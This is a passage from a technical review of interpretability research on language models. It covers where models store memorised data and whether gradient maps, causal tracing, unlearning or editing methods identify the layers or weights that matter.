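- **Layer retraining** is the test that Maini and colleagues used on image classifiers, except that the reset layers start from their pretrained weights.
- **Probing** uses a probe at each layer to tell mislabelled examples from the rest, and credits a layer with the improvement over the layer below.

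Swapping and retraining almost always ranked one of the two correct layers first. Gradients and probing did so just over 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for a random guess. The figure for gradients is an average across models, and in one of them, Pythia, the forgetting gradients were barely better than guessing.

Accuracy also depended heavily on the settings. Without correction, the gradients overstated the importance of BERT's later layers, and they tended to be largest in the final layers even in a copy of BERT whose layers were frozen. Dankers and Titov therefore subtracted the gradients of correctly labelled examples and scaled each layer by its gradient in the frozen model. On the two tasks used to choose settings, these corrections raised accuracy from 58% to 75% in BERT and GPT-Neo but left it at 58% in OPT and 8% in Pythia. GPT-Neo's accuracy was 25% with the usual gradient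 norm instead of the sum of absolute values. These percentages come from only two tasks and three pairs of layers, so the exact values are uncertain.

The failures probably occur because freezing a layer does not shrink its gradient. The backward pass still computes how the loss would change if the layer's weights changed, even though the mislabelled examples never updated them. The profile can therefore peak at a layer that could not have memorised those examples.

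Even this control is imperfect, because the two chosen layers learned the whole second task, correct labels included. A method could pass by finding where the model learned the task rather than where it memorised the wrong labels. Dankers and Titov also point out that training and freezing by layer suits methods that replace whole layers. The near-perfect scores for swapping and retraining may not carry over to models in which no layers were frozen.

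When they did let every layer learn, replacing any single layer usually made the model forget fewer than 15% of the wrong labels. In the two tasks they examined most closely in OPT, they had to replace 7 to 10 layers to undo the memorisation completely. Early layers mattered more overall, especially in tasks where the models generalised poorly. In a 24-layer version of OPT, the middle layers mattered most, which supports the suspicion that the evidence for the lowest layers is partly a result of using small models.

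In these models the forgetting gradients agreed fairly well with swapping and retraining. This is stronger evidence than agreement between two untested methods, because swapping and retraining had passed the control. But Dankers and Titov caution that both are better at ruling layers out than at identifying the crucial ones, and they advise against relying solely on gradients to locate memorisation.

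The gradient maps of memorised paragraphs come from GPT-Neo 125M. Gradients did comparatively well in these tests on that model, as on some others, but only with corrections that the paragraph study did not use. A similar map from Pythia-160M would deserve much less trust.

### Personal data in scattered weights

LACUNA tests unlearning methods, which try to make a trained model forget particular information. It works at the level of individual weights rather than layers. Boglioni and colleagues wanted to know whether these methods change the weights that store the information or only stop the model from revealing it.

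They took 1,200 invented people from an existing dataset, each with details such as an email address and a driver's licence number, and divided them into six groups. Each group had its own mask, a random 5% of the eligible weights, and no two masks overlapped. The eligible weights excluded the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.

The team then continued the pretraining of two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text, texts about these people, and questions and answers about them. Ordinary text updated every weight. A text about someone in group $g$ changed weight $\theta_i$ only if the group's mask included it:

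$$\Delta\theta_i = -\eta\, m_i^{(g)}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}$$

Here $m_i^{(g)}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. This is gradient routing applied to individual weights. The models' scores on general benchmarks stayed close to their values before the injection.

Next the team trained the last two layers to answer questions in a fixed format and kept only the people whose details the model could supply. For each kind of detail, the released test has 100 people to forget and 100 to remember. The people to forget come from three of the groups, so their details are in three masks that together cover 15% of the eligible weights.

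To score an unlearning method, Boglioni and colleagues measured how much it changed each weight and calculated the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen weight inside the forget mask changed more than a randomly chosen weight outside it, with ties counting as half. Suppose two weights inside the mask change by 5 and 2 units, and three outside it change by 4, 1 and 1. The inside weight changed more in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect method would score 1, and one that ignored the mask would score about 0.5.

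The team also tried scores based on whether a change reversed the one made during injection, or on whether it was larger than the change the same method would make in a model without the masked data. For each method, they reported the score with the highest AUC, so the results are best cases.

The tests compared three methods and an oracle. SimNPO trains the model to give the unwanted answers lower probability and can change any weight. AlphaEdit changes the MLP output matrices in layers 4 to 8, a choice based on earlier research into where models recall facts. MemFlex uses gradients to pick the modules in which the information to forget and the information to keep diverge most, and changes only those. The oracle, OracleGrad, is given the forget mask and changes only the weights inside it. Its simple objective raises the loss on the unwanted answers and lowers it on the answers to keep.

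The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model. Exact memorisation is the percentage of answer tokens that the model still gets right.

| Method | AUC | Exact memorisation, people to forget | Exact memorisation, people to remember |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 |

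SimNPO removed most of the addresses while spreading its changes almost evenly over weights inside and outside the mask. The AUCs were nearly the same for the other three kinds of detail and for the 7B model. Stopping a model from outputting information is therefore no evidence that a method found where it was stored. Unlearning email addresses with SimNPO also lowered the 7B model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark by 28.8 points.

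A method can also have an AUC near 0.5 because it changes very few weights. If it changed 2% of the weights inside the mask and none outside, nearly all comparisons would be ties and its AUC would be about 0.51. Low scores are therefore almost inevitable for AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which leave most of the network unchanged. Boglioni and colleagues checked for this by calculating the AUC within the components that each method could edit, and precision did not improve. Ties may also explain why the oracle scores below 1. It would score 0.915 if it changed 83% of the weights inside the mask and none outside.

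### Information that comes back

Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether the forgotten details could return. They fine-tuned each unlearned model on details of other people, then questioned it up to 200 times about each of the 100 people it should have forgotten. One correct answer counted as a leak. AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked email addresses for a large share of the people, SimNPO for fewer, and the oracle for the fewest.

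Boglioni and colleagues take this as evidence that precise changes erase information while imprecise ones only hide it. Other details make the link between precision and erasure less clear. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, despite an AUC close to chance. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers in the 7B model, which Boglioni and colleagues treat as an isolated exception. The oracle differs from the other methods in its objective as well as its precision. Using the oracle's objective with a random mask of equal size would show how much of its resistance comes from targeting the right weights.

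### What a scattered mask can test

LACUNA does not directly test whether gradients can find a layer, because its masks cover about the same share of every eligible layer and no single layer is the right answer. However well MemFlex chose its modules, its AUC would be about 0.5 unless it also singled out the right weights within them.

A plain gradient may be nearly unable to identify the individual weights. A weight's gradient depends on the activation at its input and the error at its output. A random mask separates weights that share an activation or an error, so gradients inside and outside the mask should be about equally large. Chang and colleagues' injected vectors are easier to find because all the weights in a vector belong to one neuron and share its activation. SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 is consistent with this reasoning, although the size of a weight's total change also depends on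 the optimiser.

A modified version could test layers by using a mask that covers one whole layer. Boglioni and colleagues tried masks made of whole attention heads and MLP neurons, and the models memorised about as much as with scattered weights. In the 1B model, each of the 14 eligible layers holds at most a fourteenth of the eligible weights, or about 7%. That may be just enough to memorise the data, since the models failed to do so with masks of 1% or 2%.

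The experimenter could then plant "qivrat" in layer 3 of one copy of the model, layer 7 of another and layer 11 of a third. A gradient profile that locates storage should peak at a different layer in each copy. If the peak stayed in the same place, the profile would reflect the model or the prompt rather than the canary's location. Dankers and Titov's control works this way with wrong labels, but nobody seems to have published the equivalent for a text canary.

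### Forced and natural storage

All these tests assume that information forced into chosen weights resembles information a model stores on its own. There are several reasons to doubt this. LACUNA's models memorised less with masks than without them, so the restriction affects learning. Boglioni and colleagues also caution that ordinary models may not store memories in a very localised way. They criticise Chang and colleagues' injection for updating the chosen weights on a single sentence, with no ordinary text to balance it. Dankers and Titov say that random wrong labels may not behave like real examples that a model has to memorise.

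In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) compared random canaries with natural text in a GPT model trained on simple children's stories. One version of the data repeated 100 of the stories 128 times each, and the other also attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They used integrated gradients and a pruning method to find the neurons responsible for the repeated text, then switched those neurons off.

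Integrated gradients worked very well for the random strings and less well for the natural stories. With both methods, removing natural stories harmed the model's predictions on new stories more than removing random strings did. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a model memorises natural text partly with the features it uses for language in general. They also prove that, in a simplified linear network, training does not converge to a solution that separates memorisation from general ability.

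A method that passes a test with random canaries may therefore do worse on a memorised paragraph or a real person's address. Chang and colleagues' definitions and LACUNA's biographical texts are closer to natural language, but in both cases the experimenters chose which weights would store the information.

Ghosal and colleagues also tried forcing the separation. They reserved some MLP neurons in each layer for repeated stories and let all other stories update only the remaining neurons. The resulting model predicted new stories much worse than an ordinarily trained one. Switching off the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this effect grew during training, although those neurons had learned only from the repeated stories.

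This happens because the masks restrict the backward pass but not the forward pass. The reserved neurons are still active while the model trains on other stories, so the remaining neurons adapt to them. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation. Cloud and colleagues got a similar result when they routed 20 tokens related to virology to a small part of a 0.7-billion-parameter model and then deleted that part. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary educational text. The damage became specific to biology only after they briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary text. It stayed specific even when they retrained the model on two of the biology texts.

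An experimenter who masks gradients knows which weights the canary changed directly. But if ordinary text trains the whole model at the same time, as in LACUNA, other weights can adjust to those changes, and recall may come to depend on those other weights too. A method that identifies some of them scores lower, even though it may have found a real part of the mechanism. Chang and colleagues prevented this adjustment by freezing all the other weights, but doing so makes the training less natural.

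In Ghosal and colleagues' own method, every story updates a shared set of neurons and also switches on its own fixed selection from a separate pool. Because any one selection is usually off, other stories interfere with it less and the shared neurons cannot come to rely on it. In the small model, switching off the whole pool raised the loss on the repeated stories to about 66% of its value in a model that had not memorised them, with little harm to predictions on new stories. Planting a canary this way would be more natural but less exact, since the shared neurons evidently still hold part of the memory.

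## Does finding the layer show where to intervene?

Suppose an experimenter knows that training stored "qivrat" in layer 12 and wants the model to forget the code or to answer "bexlo" instead. Studies of model editing suggest that changing layer 12 may work no better than changing many other layers, because where information is stored doesn't determine where a change works best.

### Five claims about a layer

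A researcher who writes that layer 12 is responsible for a canary could mean any of five things, each of which requires a different experiment.

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The canary is readable at layer 12 | Train a probe on the residual stream after layer 12 to distinguish "qivrat" from control canaries, then test it on new prompts |
| The output is sensitive to layer 12 | Compute the gradient of the output metric there |
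| Layer 12 is necessary | Replace what layer 12 adds in the canary run with what it adds in the control run, and see whether the metric falls |
| Layer 12 is sufficient | Put what layer 12 adds in the canary run into the control run, and see whether the metric rises |
| Layer 12 is the best place to edit | Make the same kind of edit at every layer, and compare its success and side effects |

The two patching experiments patch only what layer 12 adds to the residual stream, because patching the whole stream would pass both tests at every layer. For a training canary, the experimenter swaps weights instead of activations with a control model trained without the canary.

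A layer can be necessary without being sufficient. Suppose layers 8 and 12 each carry part of the evidence that the code is "qivrat", and a later layer responds only when both parts arrive. Removing either part stops the answer, but inserting only one into the control run does nothing, so experiments that insert activations one at a time miss both. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to an AND gate. It compares redundant parts to an OR gate, where inserting activations can reveal the parts but removing them one at a time cannot. A high gradient score doesn't show that a feature is necessary either. The layer-31 features had high scores, but the model still wrote French without them.

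How well a probe can read a property from a layer is an especially poor guide to whether intervening there will work. Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, studied steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which has 28 layers numbered from 0, their probes for emotion worked best at layer 27. Adding a "joy" vector there raised a separate classifier's joy score for the model's text by 0.02, as did adding a random vector. Adding joy vectors at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55.

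Wang and colleagues describe this as a 26-fold gap, but they compare one intervention with four. Layer 18 alone gave an effect of 0.15, about seven times that at layer 27, though its confidence interval just includes zero. Layer 27 is also the last layer, so no later layer can build on a change there. A fairer conclusion is that the best layer for a probe can be a very bad place to steer, but the study does not establish how much worse it is.

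An intervention in an earlier layer can fade before it reaches the output. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at layer 9, where probes performed close to their best, did not change the model's behaviour. Probes at later layers showed that the steering had an effect at first, but that the effect disappeared within a few layers, which the paper attributes to self-repair. When steering was applied over a range of layers, the effect reached the output.

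### Tracing a fact and editing it

If a model stores a fact in one layer, editing that layer should work better than editing another. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, could complete correctly.

They located each fact with causal tracing: they added noise to the subject of the prompt, restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded how much of the right answer's lost probability each window recovered. Then they used an editing method called ROME, which changes the output matrix of one MLP layer, to make the model give a false answer. They repeated the edit at nine different layers and scored each attempt as

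$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.02 to 0.99 scores 0.99.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13). The correlation was near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

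These percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Much of the variation must therefore come from the contrast between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left plenty for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

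Tracing helped most when the edit closely resembled the tracing experiment. That edit added noise to the subject and fine-tuned the model to give the right answer anyway. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than editing the layer that tracing identified.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some happen to. Layers add information to the residual stream gradually, so a strong edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving suitable input from earlier ones. In their view, causal tracing shows where a run carries information about a fact, which is a separate question from where to change the weights, so they don't conclude that the method is wrong.

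The same distinction applies to successful edits. If an experimenter edits layer 12 and the model starts answering "bexlo", then layer 12 can control the answer. The edit does not show that layer 12 held "qivrat", since the same edit might have worked in layer 5. To find out, the experimenter would have to compare edits across layers, and in GPT-J almost every layer would have turned out to be suitable.

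### Unlearning in the right weights

Causal tracing may have given these results because it located the facts badly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* by choosing the location themselves. They used Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, with a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors.

They first fine-tuned each model on 90% of the questions. Then they picked a random 10% of the MLP neurons' output vectors across the whole network and trained only those vectors on the remaining questions. They then made the model unlearn these remaining questions by changing either the same vectors or a different random 10%. They compared the two choices using four unlearning methods, running each five times.

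Knowing the right vectors made almost no difference. The average scores for the right and wrong vectors never differed by more than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting the target answers with keeping the others. The wrong vectors scored higher in four of the eight comparisons. Five runs are enough to rule out a large advantage, though not a small one.

A likely reason is that an MLP adds up its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation, so a change to one vector can offset a change to another. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2, and training on the target answers adds 3 to one entry of its vector, which raises that entry of the sum by 6. If another neuron has an activation of 1.5 on the same text, unlearning can cancel the increase by subtracting 4 from the same entry of that neuron's vector. Lee and colleagues also trained the models to match,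 layer by layer, the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the target answers. Updating the wrong vectors achieved this about as well as updating the right ones.

But both sets of vectors were spread over all the layers, so a wrong vector could often cancel the effect of a right one in the same layer. The experiment therefore shows that the exact weights hardly matter, but it doesn't show whether the layer matters. To test this, an experimenter would have to confine the target answers to one layer and unlearn them in another.

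The comparison also measured only what the models forgot and retained. It did not test whether the answers could return, which is where the oracle of Boglioni and colleagues had an advantage. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) give another reason to think location affects how long an edit lasts. They fine-tuned only selected components of two Gemma models and one Llama model to replace facts such as which sport an athlete plays.

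Guo and colleagues chose where to edit in two ways. One used causal tracing or attribution patching to measure effects on the output. The other looked for the MLP layers that look up the fact. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rose quickly. Edits to the lookup layers held up better both when the questions became multiple-choice and when the researchers retrained the model on half of the original facts and tested it on the rest. Edits guided by effects on the output were often no better than updating the whole model.

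Guo and colleagues suspect that methods based on the output tend to pick out components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Changing those components leaves the fact in the residual stream, where a different question may still bring it out. A gradient map for "qivrat" could have the same weakness. If the map peaks in late layers that put the code into the output, editing those layers might stop the usual prompt from producing the code but leave the earlier layers able to supply it.

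### Choosing an editing layer with gradients

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, use gradients to predict where edits will work, without first finding where a fact is stored. They first show that one fixed layer, which they call a golden layer, can work almost as well as a separate choice for each fact. On ZSRE, a set of factual questions, editing each fact in GPT-2 XL at its own best layer gave the new answer 100% of the time, and using one layer for all of them did so 99.9% of the time. The gap was larger for biographical texts, at 89.0% with separately chosen layers and 82.6% with a single layer.

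Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis, finds a golden layer from a sample of planned edits. For each question $q$, it computes the weight gradient of the loss on the model's old answer and on the desired new one. The score for layer $\ell$ is

$$S_\ell = \sum_q G_\ell(q, \text{old}) \cdot G_\ell(q, \text{new})$$

TracIn uses the same kind of dot product to measure the influence of one text on another. The method discards layers with unusually extreme scores and picks the highest-scoring layer from the rest. It needs no trial edits, and on GPT-2 XL it ran 30 to more than 60 times faster than testing every layer.

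Datta and colleagues tested it on three models and five datasets, using about 10% of the edits to choose the layer and the rest to evaluate that layer. The table gives overall scores on ZSRE, which combine how well the edit worked, how it affected answers to rephrased and related questions, and how well the model kept unrelated knowledge.

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Layer gradients |
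|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.635 | 0.694 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.831 | 0.855 | 0.862 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.709 | 0.751 | 0.782 |

In Datta and colleagues' experiments, choosing a layer by gradients worked better than choosing it by causal tracing, which in turn worked better than choosing at random. The second result is compatible with Hase and colleagues' work, which asked whether the trace of a particular fact predicts the best layer for that fact. Datta and colleagues instead used traces from many facts to pick one layer for all of them.

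The new method's gains were small or absent in some tests. In GPT-2 XL, it improved on causal tracing by about 2% on average across editing methods and datasets. On a dataset of recent facts, an older gradient method called SaLEM, which uses only the new answer, did slightly better than the new method with all three editing methods. On long passages of text in Gemma-3-12B, SaLEM scored 0.472 and the new method scored 0.364.

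Even a perfect prediction of which layer to edit would not show that the layer stores the fact. Datta and colleagues justify their score, $S_\ell$, by the size of the change an edit needs. If an edit has to lower the loss on the new answer by a small amount $\delta$, the smallest sufficient change to layer $\ell$ has length $\delta / \|G_\ell(\text{new})\|$. A high $S_\ell$ sets an upper limit on this length, so it identifies a layer where a small change can introduce the new answer, but it doesn't show where the old answer came from.

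This argument also doesn't fully explain why the method works. The smallest change depends only on the gradient for the new answer, so using that gradient alone should work better. But when Datta and colleagues chose the layer by the norm of that gradient, the overall score for GPT-2 XL on the biographical texts fell from 0.733 to 0.494, while the other two models' scores did not change. They argue that a large gradient for the old answer identifies a layer where the model can unlearn it. They may be right, but the tests with frozen layers showed that a layer can have a large gradient for information it never stored.

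The best layer to edit also depends on how the edit is scored, which cannot affect where the model stores the fact. For GPT-2 XL on ZSRE, layer 19 was best for producing the new answer, layer 17 for rephrased questions, layer 29 for questions that required a further step of reasoning, and layer 47, the last, for leaving unrelated knowledge unchanged. The last layer probably does well there because editing it has little effect of any kind.

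Datta and colleagues found that golden layers vary between models but much less between datasets. When one layer suits nearly every edit, we learn something about the model but very little about any one fact. So if the same layer scores highest for "qivrat" and for control canaries, its score isn't evidence that the layer learned "qivrat".

### Maps that go out of date

A map describes one checkpoint, and further training can change the parts of the network that a task depends on. Chen and colleagues tracked these changes while fine-tuning Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on tasks such as arithmetic and sentiment classification. At intervals they extracted the task's circuit, the set of connections between components that most affect the output, and added up how much each connection's effect had changed since the start.

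The circuits moved in every task, even when the team used only examples the model already answered correctly. Connections involving attention generally changed more than those involving MLPs. In Mistral, both attention and MLPs moved further when the task was to continue a repeated pattern than when it was to complete factual statements. Attention moved about 40% further, and MLPs moved nearly twice as far.

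Some of this movement may be measurement error. Chen and colleagues also compared circuits extracted from different samples of the same task's data. For attention, the rank correlation was about 0.66 on the repeated-pattern task and 0.88 on the factual one. The repeated-pattern circuits, which seemed to move most, were also the hardest to measure consistently. The distance between two maps of the same checkpoint would show how much of the movement is noise.

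The team then tested whether the original map could guide training. They trained only 800 components that the map identified as important for arithmetic, froze the rest, and compared the result with training 800 random components. Both methods did better than training the whole model, but using the map was not substantially better than choosing at random. A map taken from a model that had already completed ordinary fine-tuning did better, which suggests that the first map was out of date. Because making this later map requires fine-tuning the model first, it is useful as a test but can't serve as a shortcut.

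The original map helped slightly with unlearning biological knowledge. With the mapped components, the model forgot 73.6% of the answers and had 45.7% accuracy on another task, compared with 71.6% and 44.1% with random components. For unlearning the repeated-pattern task, the differences were under one percentage point. Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit to the stability of MLPs, which they associate with knowledge, but a difference of two percentage points is modest support for this.

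An experimenter who maps "qivrat" and then fine-tunes the model on something else should therefore map it again. The route of an input canary may change more than the storage of a training canary, if attention heads do most of the copying and MLPs most of the storing. A map made before planting does not reliably predict which layers will learn the canary, because it shows only which components matter when it is made. Chen and colleagues compared three ways of extracting circuits, and the one based on attribution patching gave the smallest changes on both tasks they tested. It also takes little compute to repeat.

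### Whether a layer is the right unit

A deeper objection is that layers are the wrong parts to look for. A canary's effect passes through particular token positions, heads and directions in the residual stream, and most of a layer's heads and neurons may have nothing to do with it. Once a layer has written a signal to the stream, all later layers can receive it. Intervening at any of several depths might then stop the effect, so naming one of them would be arbitrary.

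Small changes in a prompt's wording can also change which layer a trace identifies. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third version. These are only a few examples, but they are a good reason to map "qivrat" with several prompts before naming a layer.

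Different forms of the same knowledge may be located in different layers too. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to rules in GPT-J. The effects were largest in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the rules. The paper's editing method therefore changes both groups of layers.

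The token position of an edit can matter as much as its layer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) compared ordinary language models with models that fill in masked words in any order. In both, causal tracing pointed to early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and a gradient method and an experiment that disabled MLPs supported this location. Edits to the masked models worked best at that token and much worse at positions after the subject. They succeeded across a broad range of layers that overlapped with the traced range but did not match it exactly, so Park and Jo chose the editing layers by trying them.

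Their procedure also suggests that a coarse map can be useful without identifying the mechanism, as long as it leaves fewer places to test. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores each layer by how well a concept at that layer lines up with the model's output. On Gemma-2-2B, steering at the recommended layer was more efficient than steering at the middle layer, the usual default, for all five groups of concepts in that comparison. The ZSRE results also show that both causal tracing and gradients can pick better layers than chance.

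A map is more useful when there are more combinations of layers to search. An experimenter who wants to edit one layer of a 12-layer model can try all 12. But there are 194,580 ways to choose four layers out of 48, and only 210 if a map narrows the choice to ten. This narrowing helps only if the ten layers include a good combination, so the experimenter should also test some combinations the map excludes, along with the layers people normally edit in that model.
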